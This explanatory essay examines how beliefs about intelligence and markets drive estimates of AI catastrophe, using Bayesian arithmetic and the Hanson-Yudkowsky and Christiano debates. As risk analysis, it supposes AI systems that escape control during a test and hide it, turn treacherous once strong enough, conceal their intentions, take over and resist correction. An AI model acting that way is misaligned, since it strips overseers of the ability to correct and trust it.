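# How prior beliefs about intelligence and markets shape judgements of AI catastrophic risk

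## How a background belief enters a forecast of AI catastrophe

A forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or harm it beyond recovery. AI researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters have published such estimates, usually as a single percentage nicknamed p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects several, ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

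Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and, by Growiec and Prettner's account, traced part of their disagreement about existential risk to unequal exposure to the main arguments about AI safety. He also found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. This split looks more like a difference in background belief than a difference in reading. A background belief is a general assumption (about what intelligence is, how much power it brings, or how well markets foresee and correct danger) that affects how a person interprets everything they read afterwards.

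### What the percentage is a percentage of

Writers on the subject call the worst outcomes, human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, existential catastrophes. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simpler definition of extinction alone, partly because humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a disaster that strikes about a tenth of the world's population catastrophic, and existential only if humanity can never regain its full potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, in which people may survive and even prosper but lose any real influence over where civilisation goes.

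Counting disempowerment as "doom" can change an estimate a great deal, and studies differ on whether to count it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) asked for the probability of extinction or "unrecoverable collapse" by 2100. It defined collapse as a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year or a population below one million, lasting at least a million years in either case. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

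Suppose that by 2090 AI systems make every important decision, nobody can take the power back, and eight billion people live in comfort. A respondent to Grace and colleagues could reasonably count that as doom, but under Rosenberg and colleagues' definition no catastrophe has happened. The same person could therefore answer 30% to the first question and 3% to the second without contradiction, and a reader who saw only the two numbers would think they came from people who disagreed.

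Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of their question. The first concerned "future AI advances" in general, the second narrowed the cause to human inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a 100-year deadline. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a third definition of catastrophe, a disaster so large that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. A pandemic that killed a billion people would meet this definition but neither of the other two, provided the survivors recovered. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it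 is rapid. A p(doom) is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster states which event it covers, by when, and on what assumptions.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing a particular piece of evidence. The probability they give it afterwards, called the posterior, becomes their prior for the next piece of evidence.

Bayes' rule fixes how far the evidence should move them. It is simplest in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so that 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science, in *Bayes’ rule*, gives the version in words that comes down to this:

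posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The term confuses newcomers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls it unfortunate. In statistics, a claim's "likelihood" is how strongly it predicts the evidence, not how probable the claim itself is.

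Suppose Mara puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and Tom puts it at 20%. Both then learn that an AI system escaped its developers' control during a test and hid that it had done so. They agree that this is ten times more probable in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't.

| | Mara | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| Odds before | 1 to 99 | 1 to 4 | Tom's are 24.75 times Mara's |
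| Odds after | 10 to 99 | 10 to 4 | Tom's are 24.75 times Mara's |
| Probability after | 9.2% | 71.4% | 62 points |
| Log-odds before | −1.996 | −0.602 | 1.394 |
| Log-odds after | −0.996 | 0.398 | 1.394 |

They agreed completely about what the evidence was worth, but the gap between their probabilities grew from 19 percentage points to 62, so an onlooker would conclude that the evidence had driven them apart. The last two rows show why the gap grew, using log-odds, which are the logarithm of the odds (to base 10 here). Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so a likelihood ratio of 10 adds exactly 1 to anybody's log-odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* makes the general point that the same evidence moves everyone the same distance on this scale, while the distance in probability depends on where they started.

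If the evidence had instead been ten times more probable in a safe world, Mara's estimate would have dropped to 0.1% and Tom's to 2.4%. They would have seemed to nearly agree, but their log-odds would still have been 1.394 apart.

The log scale also shows roughly how much evidence it would take to close a disagreement. Mara would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 to reach Tom's starting point. The real groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied finished at medians of 0.12% and 20%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 208, or a little more than two pieces of tenfold evidence, which is a lot but less hopeless than the percentages suggest. Pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale only if they are independent, so two newspaper reports of the same laboratory accident should count as one.

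### Where the background belief gets in

A background belief can set a forecaster's prior. It can also change the likelihood ratio, so that the same event shifts one person's estimate more than another's. If a forecaster breaks an estimate into steps, the belief can also determine the conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

The most familiar way a background belief enters a forecast is by setting the prior. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so people take a starting point from events they consider similar. Rosenberg and colleagues found their sceptics somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction improbable. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as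 humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both comparisons are weak, because the world has sometimes changed abruptly, and the mammals, unlike people building AI, had no part in designing the species that threatened them. But neither starting point depends on anything an AI system has done, so new results about AI don't undermine either one.

Mara and Tom differ by a fixed distance in log-odds and agree fully about evidence, but background beliefs can also make people disagree about what the evidence shows. They might disagree, for example, about what to conclude from a year in which AI causes no visible large-scale harm. "Large-scale" here follows the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Smaller harms are already common, and Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which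 AI caused harm or nearly did.

Two forecasters, Nadia and Oskar, both start with a 20% probability of AI catastrophe. Nadia thinks that dangerous AI would cause smaller disasters first. She gives a year without such disasters a 30% chance in a world heading for catastrophe and a 90% chance in a safe one. Oskar expects a sudden onset, because a system with bad aims might behave well until it was strong enough to act on them (the literature calls this a treacherous turn). He gives the quiet year an 88% chance in the dangerous world and 90% in the safe one. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others. After a quiet year, Nadia's likelihood ratio, the first chance divided by the second, is one third, so her probability of catastrophe falls to 7.7%. Oskar's ratio is 0.98, so his falls only to 19.6%. Neither made a mistake, yet the same evidence left them 12 points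 apart. Their final probabilities alone would not show why, which is one argument for having people report likelihood ratios separately.

Nadia's 30% is probably too low for a single year. In the Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a measured record of accurate forecasts) put it at 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a one-in-six chance by 2031. Spread evenly, that is 3% or 4% a year, so most forecasters already expect a quiet year. One such year should change anyone's estimate only slightly, and it would take many quiet years to provide much reassurance.

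Not all worried people are like Oskar. One question Rosenberg and colleagues tested was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The worried group would be less worried if the answer were no, since years of progress would then have passed without those abilities appearing.

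A belief in early warnings can also enter a forecast at another point. Some of the Institute's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster reached a tenth of humanity. Because this is a claim about the sequence of events, it belongs in an estimate built step by step.

### Taking p(doom) apart

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, split p(doom) into four probabilities, each of which takes the outcome before it as given.

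- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. Most writers use that term for AI that changes living standards or human survival on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Growiec and Prettner set the bar higher, at machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans without help.
- p₂ is the chance that such an AI takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere.
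- p₃ is the chance that an AI which has taken over is misaligned, with goals that don't fit the long-run flourishing of humankind.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at the start is not corrigible. If those goals later prove faulty, or drift as the system rewrites itself, it resists correction.

The formula is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where the first term is the disaster that follows directly from bad goals and the second is the delayed one, from goals that were good until circumstances changed. Doom here means extinction or permanent disempowerment. If all four probabilities are 50%, the terms come to 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner label that set of values "radically agnostic". A very different set gives almost the same answer: transformative AI is certain to arrive (100%), takeover and misalignment have a 30% chance each, failure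 of correction has 50%, and the total is 19.5%. News that transformative AI had arrived would double the agnostic's p(doom) and leave the other person's where it was. All these values are the two economists' own illustrations. As far as they knew, nobody had yet asked experts for the separate steps.

The steps draw on different background beliefs, roughly as follows.

| Step | Beliefs about intelligence | Beliefs about markets |
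|---|---|---|
| p₁, arrival | Heavy: does one core ability carry over to most tasks, or does each skill need separate work? | Heavy: will investors keep paying for the research? |
| p₂, takeover | Heavy: how much power follows from greater ability? | Heavy: does competition push firms to hand decisions to AI? |
| p₃, misalignment | Heavy: can high intelligence go with any goal at all? | Some: do customers and courts punish unsafe systems in time? |
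| p₄, failure of correction | Heavy: would a capable system protect its present goals? | Slight: humans have already lost the power to interfere |

People disagree even about whether the market belief should raise or lower the estimated probability of takeover. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition makes takeover more probable. A firm that keeps slow human managers in charge loses business to one that doesn't, so even reluctant firms hand control to AI, and the effect spreads through the economy. They add that an AI pursuing almost any open-ended goal has use for resources and for its own survival. Someone who thinks competition spreads power around and rewards reliable products could see the same rivalry between firms as a reason to put p₂ close to zero.

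Background beliefs also affect forecasts of misalignment, though less starkly. Growiec and Prettner think alignment is hard partly because there is no room for trial and error, since an AI that has taken over won't let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. A reader who expects firms to fix faults version by version, under pressure from their customers, may think they will have fixed most of the errors before an AI could take over.

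A single belief often bears on several steps, so its effect compounds. Suppose a person gives each of the four steps a probability of 30%, which makes their p(doom) 4.6%. Suppose they then come to believe that intelligence is one general capacity that brings great power and is compatible with any goal, and they raise each step to 60%. Each step's probability has doubled, but p(doom) has risen to 30%, more than six times what it was.

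Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, because it sets the risk from AI to zero if AI doesn't take over. Someone whose main fear is an engineered pandemic would therefore get a misleadingly low number. Sienicki and Sienicki object more broadly to any universal formula that multiplies factors, because misuse, reckless deployment and autonomous misalignment have different causes and call for different safeguards. They also insist that evidence for one step does not support the whole pathway. For instance, a test result about AI deception might raise p₃ but not p₁. Still, even a crude list of steps is much more useful than two bare percentages for finding out where two people disagree.

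### What an efficient market would know

The market beliefs in the table concern whether markets correct danger. A separate belief is that market prices reflect danger in advance. Economists have given this belief an exact form in the efficient market hypothesis, which claims that asset prices already reflect the available information, so traders cannot reliably profit from it. Eugene Fama's 1970 review made three versions standard, which differ in what counts as available. In the weak form, prices reflect all past prices, so studying charts earns nothing extra. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, including news, company accounts and published research. In the strong form, they also reflect private information, so even an employee with inside knowledge of an AI laboratory could not beat the market. Few economists defend the strong form, since insiders do sometimes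 profit.

The semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, on which prices reflect all public information, matters most for AI risk because the arguments for catastrophe are public. If it holds, and if a coming catastrophe would change what bonds or shares are worth today, prices should show some sign of the danger. Someone who accepts both conditions will treat the absence of any sign as evidence against imminent catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio well below 1. Someone who doubts that traders have absorbed the arguments, or that they could collect on a bet that the world will end, will put the ratio close to 1 and learn almost nothing from the same prices.

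## Whether general intelligence is one capacity or many skills

Traders can price in a dangerous AI only if they have some idea of what it would be like, and people who think about AI risk start from two different pictures. On the single-capacity view, general intelligence rests on a core ability that carries over to most domains, so a machine that became good enough at learning and reasoning would soon be good at chemistry, law and lying. On the many-skills view, general intelligence is a large collection of separately acquired skills and knowledge, and calling someone intelligent just means they have many of these. Yudkowsky holds a strong version of the single-capacity view. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for the many-skills view against him since 2008.

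### Architecture and content

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in a long series of blog posts, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects along with some later material. Their stated subject was whether a single AI could overtake everyone else within weeks or hours, which Yudkowsky called "foom", but much of the argument was about whether ability comes mainly from a mind's architecture or its content. Architecture means the algorithms by which a mind learns, remembers and draws conclusions, and content means what it has picked up by using them, such as facts, techniques and habits. If architecture matters most, a few good ideas could improve a machine at everything at once, but if content matters most, someone has to gather it piece by piece.

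Hanson agreed with the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that intelligence depends mainly on content, meaning what a system knows. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, a program that revised some of its own rules, and concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. His next project, Cyc, was a database of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand as logical statements. Lenat hoped it would eventually know enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In a post titled "I Heart Cyc", Hanson praised the database's size and scope, and wrote that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, people running serious AI projects should want to import it.

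Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word inside it with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would play exactly as well as before. Cyc would keep a little logic and perhaps the number four, but everything it held about cats or cities would be just labels linked to other labels. Hanson replied that this was a terrible test, because a person who heard and spoke random labels instead of words couldn't hold a conversation either.

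Yudkowsky then said that a trainer can get a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He argued that the chimp lacks some architecture that humans have, and that Cyc had vastly less architecture than the chimp. Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimps can't, so AI had no obvious need to pass through a chimp stage.

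Yudkowsky also thought people overrate content because they can usually tell which facts and methods they used to solve a problem, but can't observe how their hippocampus stored the memories involved. All human brains have much the same circuitry, and he wrote that you basically have to look at a chimpanzee to see it vary.

Hanson argued that useful things generally consist of a great many details. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart's team used its own tools to build better tools, but this didn't start a runaway process. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thought this was because its tools still needed thousands of small insights from a large community of users. He also compared minds with cities.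 The land under New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised themselves on it, but nobody expects a genius to discover the theory of cities and design one that makes all the others obsolete.

The comparison with cities partly assumes its conclusion, since the dispute is over whether a mind is as much of a patchwork as New York. Hanson gave more systematic evidence in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He pointed out that the most cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of its citations, and that the best available locomotives improved mostly in modest steps. He thought intelligence was similar, consisting of many tools, none of them fully general.

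People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, g. Hanson argued in a 2014 post that this pattern, which seems to count against him, would appear even if the brain's parts varied independently, provided that most tasks use many parts. Suppose a brain has 100 equally important modules, whose quality varies independently from person to person, and each task draws on 50 of them at random. Two tasks will share about 25 modules, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. A sizeable general factor can therefore arise without a core ability, so the existence of g tells us much less about the dispute than it seems to.

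### Chimpanzees, elephants and dinosaurs

Yudkowsky brought up chimpanzees again in September 2021, in an online conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They were arguing about whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be gradual or abrupt.

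*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why people who expect an abrupt takeoff give so much weight to the chimpanzee. The step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first produced a cleverer monkey, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. The essay then scales evolution to the history of AI. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the roughly 66 years since AI research began, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. The comparison is forced, as the essay acknowledges, but someone who takes it even half seriously will expect little time between an AI that is an interesting toy and one that outperforms everyone.

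Yudkowsky's view depended heavily on the step from chimps to humans not being mainly about brain size. When Cotra asked him how much, he answered that if human evolution had been a matter of adding more of the same and getting predictably more in return, this would correspond to a world where intelligence was "less scary, different, dangerous-by-default". This makes sense because, if returns are predictable, developers can plot ability against size and roughly predict what the next model will do before they build it.

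He didn't think that was our world, and his argument went roughly like this.

1. Elephant brains weigh three or four times as much as human brains, so size alone doesn't produce general intelligence.
2. Elephants may have fewer synapses (the connections between neurons), as Cotra pointed out. But extra synapses would be cheap for an elephant. They would use a small share of its energy, and its head is already big enough, whereas humans pay for large heads with dangerous births.
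3. Large dinosaurs could have afforded bigger brains too, because the cost would have been small next to the cost of running such a body.
4. Neither group went down this road. Extra synapses must therefore have done less for them than for the ancestors of humans, probably because those ancestors had better algorithms for using them.

Christiano rejected the assumption that animals evolve whatever intelligence is biologically possible. Birds are clever, with small brains that use little energy, yet most animals, including primates, never evolved such brains. So animals often don't evolve intelligence that they could have, perhaps because it wouldn't have helped them much in the lives they led. Cotra similarly suggested that selection for intelligence was only weak to moderate. Christiano guessed that if primates hadn't evolved high intelligence first, elephants would have produced a "smart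 elephant" within 100 million years or so, and dinosaurs would have evolved similar intelligence within hundreds of millions.

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain had about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but almost 98% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex. This supports Christiano's remark that elephants have big brains mostly to run big bodies, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question of why they never evolved a cortex with more neurons.

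Both sides also cited the same trend as evidence. Christiano observed that brain size has grown unusually fast among primates and birds, and that the growth has sped up in both lines. Yudkowsky said this was what you would expect if intelligence depends on algorithms, because an animal with better algorithms gains more from each added neuron. Christiano could accept this, but it would imply that the important algorithms already existed in the common ancestors of chimps and humans, or much earlier, and that the later change was mostly brain growth. Cotra told Yudkowsky that he had argued for an innovation between dinosaurs and humans, but not for one between chimps and humans. He agreed that his model didn't require the later innovation in the same way.

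That exchange seems to me the most damaging to the case for an abrupt jump, because the elephant argument does not address the step that is supposed to be frightening. If the big ideas come early and years of scaling up follow, AI developers will spend those years with weaker systems that work on the same principles as the dangerous ones.

Christiano's own estimate of the last step was also shaky. He extrapolated the relation between brain size and IQ among living people down to a chimp-sized brain and got an IQ of about 40. He thought a deficit that large made it plausible that brain size explains most of the gap between chimps and humans. Yudkowsky replied that people with an IQ of 40 have mostly suffered some kind of damage, so they aren't scaled-down humans in any useful sense. He was right to object, and the extrapolation also goes far beyond the data.

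Christiano separately answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimps for inventing things, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused inventiveness. The essay compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and suddenly sells millions. AI companies want useful products from the start, so they should leave fewer such gains unused.

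Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear plants, yet the same brain later coped with nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. I find this the best evidence for the single-capacity view, since none of our ancestors needed a separate skill for metallurgy. A defender of content can say that getting from the handaxe to the reactor took thousands of generations of shared knowledge. That is true, and Hanson made the same point in other words, but chimps have had just as many years to accumulate knowledge and haven't done it.

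The participants named some evidence that would change their views. Yudkowsky expected geneticists to find many variants affecting brain circuitry that spread while hominid brains were expanding. Hanson told AI Impacts that important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his mind, though he read the existing research as pointing to several modest improvements that together allowed language and culture. Yudkowsky also said that if GPT-style language models stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, this would be evidence for a real difference in kind between humans and chimps. He declined to say which innovations would count, because he didn't want to help anyone find them.

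### Whether "general" means anything

Some researchers think the idea of general intelligence is confused. François Chollet, a former Google engineer, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. To measure this, he made ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle follows its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples.

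Language models did badly on ARC for years, which many people took as proof that they only memorised. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the original version, or 87.5% with far more computing power, and Chollet accepted that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier models could not. This weakened the argument of sceptics who had relied on his puzzles more than it weakened his definition of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by the core, so the definition fits the many-skills view less well than it first appears to.

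In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, Yann LeCun said that the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". In December 2025 he went further and called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. This is a practical consequence of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so in principle brains and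 these models could learn anything computable.

LeCun answered with a counting argument that treats the optic nerve as a million fibres, each on or off, and a visual task as a yes or no to every possible pattern. There are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 such tasks. A brain with 10^14 synapses, at 32 bits each, can take at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10^15 different forms, so it can perform only a vanishingly small share of those tasks. The Decoder quotes a later paper by LeCun and several colleagues, which also concludes that the brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems and that people feel general because they can't perceive what they are missing.

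The count is correct, but it has little to do with risk. Almost all of those tasks are random lists of answers with no pattern, and being good at one gives nobody any power. Hassabis's point in favour of generality doesn't establish a risk either, because a cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and no one fears it. A forecast of catastrophe depends on whether ability carries over among the few thousand tasks that give people power over one another, such as engineering, persuasion and planning. Two people could agree with LeCun about the terminology and still disagree completely about whether ability carries over among those tasks.

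Hassabis doesn't treat high test scores as proof of generality. In January 2026 he called the systems of the day "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). By October he expected AGI within two or three years, according to a Chinese report on an interview with him, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). But he still described the race for scores on fixed tests as optimisation for narrow tasks. He would rather test a model by giving it only what scientists knew before 1901 and seeing whether it could come up with Einstein's 1905 papers.

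### From the belief to the estimate

Suppose an AI would need five abilities to take power from humans: long-range planning, persuasion, hacking, biology and hiding its intentions. Two forecasters agree that each ability has a 50% chance of reaching the required level by some date. The first thinks a single capacity drives all five, so they would arrive together, and the chance of having the full set is 50%. The second thinks the abilities are independent, so the chance is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. Their estimates for the full set differ by a factor of sixteen, even though they agree about each ability.

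Real abilities surely lie between these extremes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that human skills sometimes support one another, sometimes have little connection and sometimes interfere with each other. But the argument for risk doesn't need intelligence to be literally a single quantity. MIRI's reply to a critic, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, replaces "intelligence" with programming ability and a long list of specific reasoning abilities that tend to rise with it, and finds the argument no less plausible. In the example, all that matters is how strongly the five abilities correlate, whatever the cause.

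The many-skills view is also less reassuring over the long run than it seems. Suppose danger requires five abilities, and developers keep working until each has a 90% chance of reaching the required level. The chance that all five reach it is then 59%, even if the abilities are unrelated. Someone who holds this view should therefore expect danger to come later, but can't conclude from that alone that it won't come.

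How abruptly AI overtakes people depends partly on where human ability sits on the scale of intelligence. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains Yudkowsky's view that people misjudge this. They picture the distance from a mouse to a chimp as about equal to the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein, when by most objective measures the distance between two humans is trivial. If he is right, an AI that improved at a steady rate would spend a long time below human level and then pass through the whole human range very fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a numerical version, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but the rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, changes society completely. If abilities arrive separately, there may be no such year, because an AI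 could pass Einstein at physics while still struggling with something a child can do.

Whether abilities arrive separately or together affects the chance of warning signs. An AI whose abilities come one at a time will probably try harmful things before it can do them well, and people will notice. One whose abilities come together may go from harmless to unstoppable with little in between. Suppose the chance of a clear warning is 90% in the first case and 30% in the second, and that people who get a warning fix the problem 70% of the time. The problem then goes unfixed 37% of the time if abilities come separately and 79% of the time if they come together. Multiplying these by the earlier 3% and 50% gives a chance of successful takeover of about 1% on one view and 40% on the other. These inputs are invented, and an AI skilled at hiding its intentions would make warnings rarer on either view.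 Still, the gap is about as wide as the gaps between real forecasters, even though both sides in the example agree about how fast each ability is improving and whether AI will have good goals.

### The two views and current AI

Models trained on broad collections of text, code and images now do research-level mathematics and complete programming jobs that would take a professional a full day. Their abilities carry over widely between subjects, even though nobody built them subject by subject. But those abilities have grown unevenly. For years, language models could write working programs while they failed ARC puzzles that most people find easy. This is difficult to explain if intelligence is strictly one capacity, because the two abilities should then have improved together.

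*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI system's strengths and weaknesses need not match human ones. Odd errors therefore don't by themselves prove that a system lacks general intelligence, and an excellent result on one type of task doesn't guarantee that it will do well on others.

A fairer test is to ask what Yudkowsky and Hanson each expected. Both wrote enough to make this possible, though neither made many precise forecasts.

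| What happened | Yudkowsky (single capacity) | Hanson (many skills) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc did not lead to general AI | Predicted it plainly in 2008 | Expected more, then allowed by 2011 that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind |
| Progress took enormous computing power | Missed it: he guessed that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop | Predicted it: he credited hardware more than new designs |
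| AI developers settled on similar designs and shared improvements | Missed it: he expected designs to stay incompatible | Predicted it from the history of other technologies |
| The best general models learned from a vast stock of human writing | Explained it afterwards | Predicted that content would matter, but not that AI would absorb it from ordinary text |
| One model can do many unrelated jobs | Predicted that an AI able to do one humanlike job could learn many | Explained it afterwards |
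| Abilities grew unevenly | Explained it afterwards | Predicted it in outline |

Hanson predicted how AI gets made rather well, but he was worse at predicting what the resulting systems could do. In the comments on his Cyc post, he wrote that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use random human writings. AIs that could use human writings came first, which matters because they gather content far faster than Lenat's staff could type it in. His timing also looks worse now. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and he saw nothing special in the AI boom of the time.

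Yudkowsky has claimed more credit than the record supports. In 2021 he said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even he had argued when debating Hanson, so by his own account he hadn't predicted it. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, which taught itself Go without any human games and beat all its predecessors, as proof that accumulated human knowledge counts for little. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much such knowledge. His reply looks better since the arrival of language models, which depend on human writing.

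The 2021 test about architecture also came out closer to Christiano's side, at least for the next few years. Leading language models kept improving through 2025 on variations of the transformer, the design that GPT-3 already used. The largest change was training them to reason at length before they answer. Yudkowsky never said whether something like that would count as a new architecture, so the result doesn't prove him wrong, but it doesn't really support him either.

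In the example with five abilities, a 3% chance of having them all now looks much too low, because abilities that nobody trained separately have risen together, though 50% looks too high because they have not all risen at the same pace. Much of the warning may also come from unreliability. If each step of a secret twenty-step plan has a 97% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds only 54% of the time, and many of the failures would be visible. But this source of safety can disappear without any new kind of intelligence, because the same plan succeeds 94% of the time if each step is 99.7% reliable.

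## How much power more intelligence would bring

An AI that rarely makes mistakes could still lack power, because most undertakings may be limited by things other than good thinking. Someone who holds the single-capacity view can also believe this. They would expect an AI to outthink people at chemistry, law and lying, but to achieve only about as much as a brilliant person with no money, laboratory or friends. They would disagree with Yudkowsky about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra achievement or power follows from an increase in cognitive ability.

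The returns to intelligence may be high in one activity and low in another. In AI research, extra intelligence helps make the next AI more intelligent, so each gain can lead to another. In the physical and social world, an AI has to direct molecules, machines and people. A forecaster could reasonably expect huge returns in AI research and modest ones everywhere else.

### A growth model for AI research

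In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the mechanism as a loop: better AI systems enlarge the effective workforce of AI researchers, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. How the loop behaves depends on how much each round adds. The simplest model is

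dA/dt = cA^k

where A is the AI's capability at research, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which capability grows. The constant c sets the overall pace and absorbs whatever the model holds fixed, such as the number of chips. The exponent k is how strongly present capability affects the speed of improvement. If k is 0, better AI doesn't help and capability grows in a straight line. If k is 1, an AI twice as capable improves twice as fast, which is exponential growth, with every doubling taking the same time.

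For any other k, each doubling starts from twice the capability of the one before, so it must add twice as much, and it does so 2^k times as fast. It therefore takes 2/2^k, or 2^(1−k), times as long, which is 0.71 times for k = 1.5 and 1.41 times for k = 0.5. The table is based on a first doubling that takes a year.

| k | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
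|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4 years | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 16 months | 14 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3 months | 3.3 years |

Two people who put k at 0.5 and 1.5 can agree about this year's progress and still disagree about whether a thousandfold improvement takes three years or a human lifetime. Most of the literature covers only whether k is above or below 1. The middle rows suggest that this is too crude for forecasting a decade or so ahead, because 0.9 and 1.1 are on opposite sides of 1 but give results that differ only by a factor of two over ten doublings.

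The exponent matters for catastrophe because not everything would speed up along with AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that rapid self-improvement would probably outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. It would also make the jumps between releases larger, removing the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems. A single AI with bad aims could also corrupt all its successors.

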